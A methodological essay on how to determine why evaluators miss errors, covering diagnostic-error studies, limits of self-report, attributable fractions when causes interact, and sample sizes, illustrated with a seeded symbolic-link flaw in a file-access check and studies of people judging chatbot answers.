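Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, studied 100 errors from hospital practice, found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. They examined the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. They identified 548 contributing factors in 93 of the cases, nearly six per case. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, and Mamede and colleagues put its share at around 3%.

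The coded studies give much higher shares:

| Study | Whose errors | Basis for the cause | Put down to knowledge or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graber and colleagues | Doctors, real patients | Records and some interviews | About 3% |
| Frey and colleagues | 24 physicians | Written explanations and opened screens | 17% |
| Tausendfreund and colleagues | 23 physicians | Written justifications and treatment choices | 35% |
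| Braun and colleagues | 88 students | Written explanations and opened screens | 41% |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the method alone. Students know less than practising doctors, and researchers chose the endocrinology cases for their difficulty. The shares also depend on what researchers count. For example, if 3% of the 548 factors were gaps in knowledge, those roughly 16 gaps could have affected as many as 16 patients.

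Still, there is good reason to doubt the low figure. Braun and colleagues suggest that the hospital review lacked the information to reveal gaps in knowledge and may have attributed them to other causes, such as premature closure. One of the review's examples is a patient with muscle pain after a car crash who turned out to have a ruptured spleen. Saying that the doctor closed the case too early doesn't explain why the spleen never came up. The cause could have been haste or not knowing how such an injury can present. People who know fewer alternatives also think of fewer, so a lack of knowledge can look like a failure to consider alternatives. In the Erasmus experiment, too, mistakes that looked like pure bias were concentrated among residents who knew less about the diseases.

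Braun and colleagues object that if missing knowledge caused premature closure, it should become rarer with experience, yet it is a more prominent cause of error among experts than among students. But premature closure can become rarer and still account for a larger share of errors if other errors fall faster. For example, if someone goes from two premature closures among ten errors to one among three, the number halves while the share rises from 20% to 33%.

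Expert reviews can also find too many causes. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* describes a review of 30 emergency-department cases that identified 25 kinds of bias on 168 occasions, typically five or six per case. Anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression, appeared in 16 cases. Without a similar review of cases that ended well, we can't tell whether these biases are more common in failures than in ordinary medical reasoning.

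### How knowing the outcome changes the cause

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians, members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, to read eight accounts of how a doctor had investigated a patient and mark which biases from a list were present. The cases were ambiguous, according to a summary of the study. In half of them, the outcome implied that the doctor's main diagnosis was correct, and in the other half that it was wrong.

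The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, barely above chance.

This is compatible with the high kappas in the studies of written explanations, where two coders from one team shared definitions and chose one category for each error. The 37 physicians worked alone and could mark any number of biases. But coders who know that an answer is wrong can agree with each other and still share the same hindsight bias.

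Hiding the outcome from coders is difficult in medicine, because a good coder will recognize a wrong diagnosis. It is easier with the matched versions of the file-access check. Some evaluators will approve the version with the link flaw, and others will correctly approve the version with neither flaw. Both groups could give the same justification, that the path has to start inside the permitted directory and is therefore safe. The experimenters can remove any mention of abspath or realpath, mix the justifications and ask coders who haven't seen the code which evaluators seem unaware of links. If missing knowledge explains many of the misses, the coders should find more signs of it among the evaluators who approved the flawed version. If they find as many signs in both groups, the justifications don't explain the misses.

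### Programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers

Researchers have also used interviews to explain why people miss errors in AI output. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) took questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, judged its answers alongside answers written by people. They had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They averaged about five questions each, producing 56 pairs of ratings.

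The participants overlooked incorrect answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues interviewed them afterwards and asked why. Seven said that the explanations had seemed logical and thorough, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers then tested whether overlooking an incorrect answer was related to expertise in its topic and found no significant relationship.

The sample is too small to show that the six participants were wrong about themselves. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if participants reached all the questions equally often, they judged about 35 incorrect answers. If half of those were on topics the participant knew well and half on topics they did not, the difference in miss rates between the halves would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 32 percentage points. Even if people really missed 55% of the errors on unfamiliar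 topics and 25% on familiar ones, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

Three features of the design make the test weaker still:

- Participants could skip a question if they didn't know the topic, which removed some of the cases where a lack of expertise would have mattered most.
- They rated their own familiarity with each topic. Someone can know JavaScript well and still lack the one fact that exposes an error.
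- Each person judged about three incorrect answers on average. The usual form of the test treats every judgment as independent, although one careless participant could account for several misses.

The paper also reports percentages without the counts behind them. The exact miss rate is 39.34%, a figure that takes at least 61 answers to produce. Participants judged only 56 answers from ChatGPT, so the rate can't be a simple share of them.

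Kabir and colleagues are less cautious about the other popular explanation. They state as a finding that users overlook errors because the answers are comprehensive and well written, although this too rests mainly on what participants said after learning which answers were wrong. Experimenters could test this explanation by putting the same error in a polished answer and a plain one, and randomly assigning who reads which. To test the role of expertise, they could give half of the participants the fact needed to spot each error.

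### Causes inferred from scores and comments

Some researchers infer a cause without asking evaluators about the miss. *Plausibility as Failure*, published in December 2025, attributes evaluators' misses to skimming and keyword matching. Its evidence comes from three evaluators, who scored and commented on answers from four chatbots in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions. Two analysts looked for patterns in the scores and comments. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to one research team, and none of the instruments recorded what anyone read.

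The main pattern was that long answers with many references scored well even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. Skimming is one possible explanation. When one chatbot planned a journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest relevance score because it lacked an actual train timetable. Another made a similar complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment. The third may have skimmed the answer, or may have noticed the gap and thought it unimportant.

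In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers regard this list as speculative and misleading, but none of the evaluators objected to it. The researchers also report that evaluators tended to value additional information even when it was irrelevant, so the evaluators may have read the whole reply and found the list helpful. In that case, they disagreed with the researchers about what counts as an error.

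The analysts sensibly guarded against hindsight by rating the answers themselves before they read the evaluators' comments. But they had written the questions, so they knew which ones contained a false premise. According to the paper, the motives behind evaluators' scores are "not always obvious". The analysts could have learned more with little effort by asking the evaluators which parts they had read closely.

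### Can people report why they missed something?

Debriefs rely on people knowing the causes of their own judgments, which psychologists have disputed for decades. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgments using general beliefs about what influences people, and that outsiders share these beliefs. The code reviewers who denied that the order of the files had affected them may have been doing the same.

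Studies of *choice blindness* show that people can also explain decisions they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Most failed to notice, and many explained the supposed choice, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Similarly, an evaluator who looks at an error after the experimenter has revealed it may build an explanation from what they see now.

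Even a denial can be unreliable. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object on a screen could still answer questions about its colour, shape or position better than chance. The participants also tended to say "no" when unsure. An evaluator who says "I never saw that line" may therefore have registered it faintly but not been sure enough to say so.

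Staal and colleagues argue that clinicians are not fully aware of their reasoning because some of its steps are fast and unconscious. This was one reason the researchers tracked eye movements.

Ericsson and Simon, whose theory also underlies thinking aloud, accept part of this criticism. They expect people to make up a plausible answer when asked about something that was never in short-term memory, such as the effect of a stocking's position, but not when asked about a specific thought, such as "could a link get round this?" Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they have been attending to. Both sides therefore trust answers to "what did you look at?" more than answers to "why did you miss it?"

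The newer findings limit this agreement, because people sometimes misreport even a specific event, such as whether they noticed a line. They may also forget a brief doubt within minutes. Reports of events are still easier to check than reports of causes, since a screen recording can confirm that someone scrolled past a line.

### Questions about events

A debrief on the link flaw could therefore begin before the experimenter reveals anything, with the least suggestive questions first:

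| Question | Cause it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| "Which parts did you read closely, and which did you skim?" | Inattention to the passage |
| "What kinds of problem were you looking for?" | Inattention to security flaws |
| "Did anything bother you that you left out of your report?" | High reporting threshold |
| "Was the function in that line abspath or realpath?" | Inattention, if the evaluator can't tell |
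| "What does abspath do with a symbolic link?" | Missing knowledge |
| After showing the flaw: "Did you think of links during the review, during these questions, or only now?" | Inattention, if the evaluator knew the fact but thought of links late |

The order of the questions matters because later ones reveal the answers to earlier ones. Once the experimenter has mentioned links, evaluators can't reliably say whether they had already thought of them, so the last question asks when the thought first came. An evaluator who thought of links during the review, knew how abspath handles them and still approved the code probably failed to infer the error from those facts, unless they had a doubt and didn't mention it.

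Evaluators who are reluctant to claim a faint memory can still be asked to choose between abspath and realpath. Suppose 100 evaluators say they didn't notice which function the code used, and 65 choose correctly when told to guess. Correcting for guessing gives (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 30%, so about 30 of the 100 had some memory of the line. However, some may have guessed abspath, the correct answer, because it is the more familiar name. Testing a group that reviewed the realpath version would show how large that bias is.

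Experimenters should ask evaluators who found the flaw the same questions, since they may report skimming as often as those who missed it. Experimenters should also compare the two groups' confidence ratings. In the endocrinology study, median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses, so asking the physicians how sure they were would not have exposed the errors.

Nisbett and Wilson's argument suggests another control for experimenters who still want to ask reviewers why they missed a flaw. The experimenters can describe the task and the flaw to people who never reviewed the code and ask them why a reviewer might miss it. If these outsiders cite haste, inexperience and other causes in about the same proportions as the reviewers do, the reviewers' explanations may reflect common beliefs about mistakes and are weak evidence about what happened in the review.

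## Dividing misses among causes that act together

The coders in the endocrinology study gave each wrong diagnosis a single cause, so the causes' shares had to add up to 100%. But an evaluator can miss an error in a line of code both because they lack a fact and because they run short of time. When causes combine like this, each cause's share depends on how the experimenters count, and part of the division stays unknown no matter how many people take part.

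### How one miss can have two causes

Suppose Anna and Ben each miss the symbolic-link flaw in a ten-minute review. Neither knows that abspath does not follow links.

Anna read the line but missed the flaw. She would have found it if someone had told her the fact. She would also have found it with ten more minutes, because she would have created a link and tried it. Ben ran out of time before he reached the line. Even with more time, he would have seen nothing wrong without the fact, so he needed both.

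Epidemiologists describe such cases with terms that Kenneth Rothman developed for the causes of disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and a *component cause* as any condition in that set. Anna's ignorance and her lack of time are components of one sufficient cause, so removing either would have prevented her miss. Ben's miss had two sufficient causes, either of which would have produced it alone.

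Rothman and Greenland count a condition as a cause of an event if, with everything else fixed, the event would not have happened when it did without that condition. By this test, missing knowledge and lack of time each caused Anna's miss, but neither caused Ben's. Among 100 people like Anna, experimenters would attribute 100% of the misses to missing knowledge and 100% to lack of time. Among 100 people like Ben, they would attribute none to either, although giving everyone both kinds of help would prevent every miss.

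In a made-up example from Rothman and Greenland, the shares of cases attributed to two causes add up to more than 100%. The yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are causal, people who do both would have 9 fewer cases per 100,000 if they had not smoked and 8 fewer if they had not drunk. That attributes 75% of their cases to smoking and 67% to alcohol, a total of 142%, because cases that needed both count twice.

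The shares of misses explained by different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one miss can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics objected that smoking, diet and alcohol together left too small a share for this to be true. Rothman and Greenland call that objection fallacious because it depends on each case having only one cause. It would be the same mistake to conclude that if haste explains 70% of misses, missing knowledge can explain at most 30%.

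The shares also depend on who takes part and under what conditions. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl whose legs turn yellow only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the colour is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will attribute it to diet. Likewise, experimenters who recruit only security engineers may find that missing knowledge explains almost no misses of the link flaw, and experimenters who give everyone unlimited time may find that haste explains almost none.

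### A constructed factorial experiment

In a *factorial design*, experimenters randomly assign evaluators to every combination of two or more kinds of help. In an invented example, 400 evaluators review the file-access check with the link flaw, 100 in each of four groups.

| | Ordinary time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the fact | 80% miss the flaw | 65% miss it |
| Told the fact | 60% miss it | 20% miss it |

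Giving the evaluator both kinds of help removes 60 of the 80 misses. The number of those 60 attributed to supplying the fact depends on which help comes first.

| Order | Removed by the fact | Removed by extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Fact first, then time | 20 points (25% of the 80 misses) | 40 points (50%) |
| Time first, then fact | 45 points (56%) | 15 points (19%) |
| Average of the two orders | 32.5 points (41%) | 27.5 points (34%) |

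Missing knowledge therefore accounts for 25% or 56% of the same misses, depending on the order in which causes are removed, and both figures are correct. Epidemiologists call such figures *sequential attributable fractions*. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines one as the share of cases prevented by removing a cause and all those earlier in the order, minus the share prevented by removing only the earlier ones. In a study of chronic cough cited by *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust accounts for 10.0% if it comes second and would probably account for more if it came first.

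Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be removed. This gives each cause a single figure, and the figures add up to the joint total. Three causes have six possible orders, and four have 24. But the average does not describe the effect on any group in the experiment, since no group's miss rate falls by 32.5 points when it gets the fact.

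The sequential figures are more useful for making a decision. A company can expect a reference note on links to lower the miss rate by 20 points if its reviewers are always in a hurry, and by 45 points if they already have ample time.

The same table yields another pair of shares if the experimenters start from the fully helped group and take help away. Of that group's 80 detections, 45 (56%) would disappear without the fact and 40 (50%) without the extra time, for a total of 106%. Starting from the unhelped group, the fact alone removes 25% of the misses and the extra time alone removes 19%, for a total of 44%. Knowledge and time can look like overlapping causes if a paper reports only the pair that totals 106%, or like two weak causes if it reports only the other.

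### Studies that crossed knowledge with time or effort

Few experiments on finding errors cross knowledge with time. The closest study comes from accounting. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Knowledge on Key Word Selection Behavior*, Spilker (1995) had tax professionals and graduate students choose search terms for a question about partnership tax. Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how to research it each improved their choices when time was limited. The main finding was that people who knew how to research a question responded better to time pressure than people who did not.

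That is an interaction, but it seems to run the opposite way from the constructed example, where extra time helps people with the fact more (40 points against 15). If evaluators behaved like Spilker's researchers, time pressure would hurt those with the knowledge less, so extra time would mainly help those without it. But choosing search terms differs from noticing a flaw, so an experimenter should not assume either direction in advance.

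Other studies cross information with payment, which should change effort. *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* assigned 662 Americans to four groups who judged whether news claims were true. Only some could look up fact-checkers' verdicts, and only some earned a bonus on top of a fixed payment. This nearly crosses information with effort, but participants with access could choose not to look. A bonus might then work partly by making people look up the verdict, which would mix the effects of information and effort. To separate them, experimenters would have to show the verdict to everyone in the groups that get it.

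In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 5,387 people to test payment and a pop-up about professional fact-checkers' techniques, such as looking for information on other websites. The pop-up teaches a way to find facts but supplies none, so an improvement could mean that people lacked the technique or that they knew it and had not bothered to use it.

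### What unlimited data would leave unknown

Even if the experimenters in the constructed example recruited a million evaluators and measured all four miss rates perfectly, they could not tell how many people resemble Anna and how many resemble Ben, because each person can review the code for the first time under only one condition.

Experimenters can partly divide the misses among their causes by assuming that nobody who would find the flaw with less help would overlook it with more. This assumption leaves six types of evaluator.

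| Type | Number in every 100 |
|---|---|
| Finds the flaw without help | 20 |
| Needs the fact; extra time alone is no use | 5 to 20 |
| Needs extra time; the fact alone is no use | 0 to 15 |
| Either kind of help is enough (Anna) | 0 to 15 |
| Needs both (Ben) | 25 to 40 |
| Misses the flaw even with both | 20 |

The two twenties come directly from the experiment. Twenty people find the flaw unaided, and 20 miss it with both kinds of help. To get the other four rows, let *f* be the number who need only the fact, *t* the number who need only time, *e* the number for whom either is enough, and *b* the number who need both. The fact alone removes 20 misses, extra time alone removes 15, and both together remove 60:

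f + e = 20

t + e = 15

f + t + e + b = 60

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Solving them in terms of *e* gives

f = 20 − e

t = 15 − e

b = 25 + e

None of the numbers can be negative, so *e* lies between 0 and 15, which gives the ranges in the table. If *e* is 0, then 20 people need only the fact, 15 need only time and 25 need both. If *e* is 15, then 5 people need only the fact, nobody needs only time and 40 need both. The two groups would produce identical results in all four cells.

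The experiment does show that some people need both kinds of help. Giving both together yields a benefit of 60 points, which is 25 more than the sum of their separate benefits (35 points). The number of people who need both always exceeds the number for whom either is enough by that same 25. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* gives the general test. If neither kind of help can ever harm, a joint benefit larger than the sum of the separate benefits implies that some people benefit only from the combination.

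Averaging the two orders credits the fact with everyone who needs only the fact, plus half of those who need both and half of those for whom either is enough. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same even split to divide responsibility for lung cancer between a tobacco company and an asbestos company. According to its table of cases, tobacco's share is 51.8% and asbestos's is 45.5%, though the paper's worked sum swaps the two. An even split may be fair in a lawsuit, but it is a rule for sharing blame and does not come from the data.

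Their main example has the same structure as the evaluators' experiment. In a Norwegian county, lung cancer affected 0.12% of men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked and 4.51% of those with both exposures. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, then among the men with both exposures who developed it, 67% to 79% needed the combination, 6% to 19% needed only smoking and 0% to 12% needed only asbestos.

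Luo and colleagues show two ways to replace such ranges with single numbers. The older one picks the most even division that fits the data, which statisticians call the maximum-entropy solution. For the lung cancers, it puts the share that needed both exposures at 69%. For the evaluators, it gives 15 who need only the fact, 10 who need only time, 5 for whom either is enough and 30 who need both. The miss rates do not favour this division over the extremes.

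Their own method uses an extra measurement, such as body weight, and assumes that it follows a bell curve within each type, with a different centre or width for each. It gives 71%, but the researchers generated the body weights for the example. An experimenter could try the same with evaluators' confidence ratings, but the precision would then come from an assumption about how those ratings are distributed.

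The assumption that help never causes a miss may also be false. Someone with extra time may talk themselves out of a correct doubt, and someone who is given the fact about abspath may assume that the author has already handled it. The data can contradict the assumption, for example if the group with extra time misses the error more often than the group without, but they cannot prove that it holds for every person. Without the assumption, there are 16 possible types of people, and the number who need both kinds of help could be anything from 0 to 60.

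Language models are a partial exception because experimenters can start the same model fresh in each of the four conditions. If its answers barely vary between runs, the experimenters can see which type it is.

### A group's rate and one person's miss

Ben's manager may want to know whether Ben missed the flaw because he lacked the fact. For such questions, *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. Here the event is the miss, and the suspected cause is that Ben was not told the fact.

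In a randomized experiment, let *m₀* be the miss rate without the fact and *m₁* the miss rate with it. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two limits:

(m₀ − m₁) / m₀ ≤ PN ≤ min(m₀, 1 − m₁) / m₀

The lower limit is zero if the numerator on the left is negative. With ordinary time, m₀ is 0.80 and m₁ is 0.60, so the limits are 0.20/0.80 = 25% and 0.40/0.80 = 50%. Only 40 people in 100 find the flaw after hearing the fact, so not having the fact can have caused at most 40 of the 80 misses that occur without it, which gives the upper limit. If hearing the fact never causes a miss, the probability is exactly 25%.

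Among people who had extra time and still missed the flaw, the same calculation gives 45/65, or at least 69%. The earlier figure of 56% divides the same 45 by the 80 misses that occurred without any help. US courts have sometimes held a company responsible when exposure to its product at least doubled a risk, on the grounds that the exposure then more likely than not caused a given case. By this standard, missing knowledge is the probable cause of a miss among people with extra time, because lacking the fact more than tripled their miss rate, from 20% to 65%. Among people with ordinary time, lacking the fact raised the miss rate by only a third, which does not meet the standard.

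A probability of 25% means that, of the people in that group who missed the flaw, about one in four would have caught it if they had been told the fact. It does not mean that lack of the fact was a quarter of the cause of any one person's miss. Without more information about an evaluator, 25% is a reasonable probability for that person. If a knowledge test shows that the evaluator already knew the fact, the figure no longer applies, because telling them could only have reminded them of it.

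Group rates can mislead when people choose their own conditions. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients randomly given the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 without it, which suggests only a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, against 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 14 in 1,000 patients would die without the drug, or 28 among these 2,000 people. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of them. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, which means the drug killed Mr. A.

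Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, but real evaluators also choose how long to spend and whether to look things up. A trial that randomly cuts everyone's time measures the average effect of haste. People who hurry at work may do so because they already know the material or because they don't care, so haste may affect them differently.

### How many evaluators such experiments need

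Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups with miss rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the usual formula for the number in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Comparing 80% with 60% takes about 82 evaluators in each group.

Testing whether the two kinds of help reinforce each other means comparing four rates at once, and each adds sampling error. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, give formulas for factorial experiments with a yes-or-no outcome. With two kinds of help and the two-sided 5% test used above, theirs comes to approximately

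n = 7.84 × [the sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / I²

where *I* is the interaction, here 0.25. The sum is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.2275 + 0.16 = 0.7875, so each group needs about 99 people, or 396 in all.

Twenty-five points is a very large interaction. Detecting a 10-point interaction, with otherwise similar miss rates, would take about 620 people in each group. Even with 100 in each group, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, both for the interaction and for the lower end of the range of 25 to 40 people who need both. With 40 in each group, roughly the size of the groups in the 2022 checklist experiment, researchers would detect even the 25-point interaction less than half the time.

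Each extra kind of help doubles the number of groups. Pashley and colleagues reanalysed a pilot experiment in which 96 California lawyers, in eight groups of 12, received an email from a supposed client whose name and details signalled race, gender and income. The race signal changed the reply rate by 19 percentage points, but a repeat of the same size would have only a 53% chance of detecting an effect that large. They calculate that detecting the three largest effects together would take 768 lawyers.

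Experimenters can recruit fewer people by giving each evaluator several errors, although one person's results tend to resemble each other. If those results correlate at 0.2, four errors provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, so 40 evaluators in each group could replace 99 who each see one error. The result would then be an average over the four errors, each of which might have a different mix of causes.

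### A study that combines the designs

A single study can use most of the methods in turn, provided that each step reveals more than the one before. *Who Thinks First* (2026) is a useful model for written material. Its participants judged eight AI-written passages of about 150 words each against four source summaries, which they could consult. Some passages misrepresented the evidence and others drew a conclusion that it did not support. The researchers checked each passage by hand and rotated the material so that the flawed passages differed between participants. Participants could find both kinds of error using the summaries alone, so a study of missing knowledge has to add errors that only an outside fact exposes, such as the advice about simvastatin and grapefruit juice.

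Here is one possible sequence, with the link flaw as the example:

1. **Seeded task.** Each evaluator reviews eight short items in a fixed time, without reference material. Four contain a target error and an easier control error, and four are clean. Evaluators rate their confidence in each verdict, and software logs what is on their screen.
2. **Unaided second look.** Everyone reviews all the items again for the same length of time. People who found every error do so too, so the request does not reveal that anything is wrong.
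3. **Graded hints.** For each target error, the experimenters randomly choose one of two tracks. On the reminder track, they point to the line and ask the evaluator to consider links. On the fact track, they do the same and add that abspath does not follow links. Evaluators on the fact track who still miss the flaw get a leading question about what the test returns for a link. Clean items get matching hints.
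4. **Knowledge test.** Evaluators answer two questions about each fact that the experimenters withheld, mixed with unrelated questions. A question about a fact they have just received would test only whether they remember the hint.
5. **Debrief.** The experimenters ask about events, such as doubts that the evaluator left out of the report, before they reveal any error.

The sequence is biased because evaluators always get extra time before they receive the fact. Anyone who needed both will find the flaw only at the third step and seem to have lacked only knowledge. In the constructed example, the second look would remove 15 misses and the fact would remove 45. To measure the fact's effect without extra time, the experimenters need a separate group of about 100 people who receive it before a single review. Even then the ranges stay as wide as before, because nobody can tell which of the 15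 people who succeeded on the second look would also have succeeded with the fact alone.

The table lists what can happen after an evaluator misses the link flaw in the first review.

| Result | Causes that fit | More than one? | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows that the line was never on screen, and the evaluator finds the flaw on the second look | Inattention | No | |
| The evaluator had the line on screen the first time and finds the flaw on the second look | Inattention, or limited reasoning that needed more time | Yes | Gaze or think-aloud records from some evaluators |
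| Finds it after the reminder | Inattention, or a doubt that the reminder confirmed | Yes | False alarms on clean items after the same reminder |
| Misses it after the reminder and fails the knowledge test | Missing knowledge, alone or with limited reasoning | Yes | How many on the fact track succeed once they have the fact |
| Misses it after the reminder, passes both test questions and reports no doubt | Limited reasoning | No | |
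| Finds it after the reminder and the fact together | Missing knowledge, or inattention that the reminder alone would have cured | Yes | How many succeed on the reminder track |
| Has the fact but finds the flaw only after the leading question | Limited reasoning, alone or with missing knowledge | Yes | Test results on the reminder track |
| Describes the flaw in the debrief, before the reveal, as a doubt from the first review | High reporting threshold | No | |

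Comparing the two tracks can divide a group's ambiguous results among the causes. Suppose 65 of every 100 evaluators still miss the flaw after the second look. On the fact track, 45 of every 65 then find it, compared with 20 of every 65 on the reminder track. If the fact never hinders anyone, 25 of every 65 needed the fact as well as the reminder. The other 20 who succeeded on the fact track would have managed with the reminder alone, but their answers don't show which evaluators these were.

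Later steps also have fewer people, because evaluators who have already found the flaw drop out of the comparison. Distinguishing a 69% success rate on the fact track from a 50% rate on the reminder track takes about 104 people per track who still miss the flaw. If 35% have found it by then, each track must start with about 160 people.
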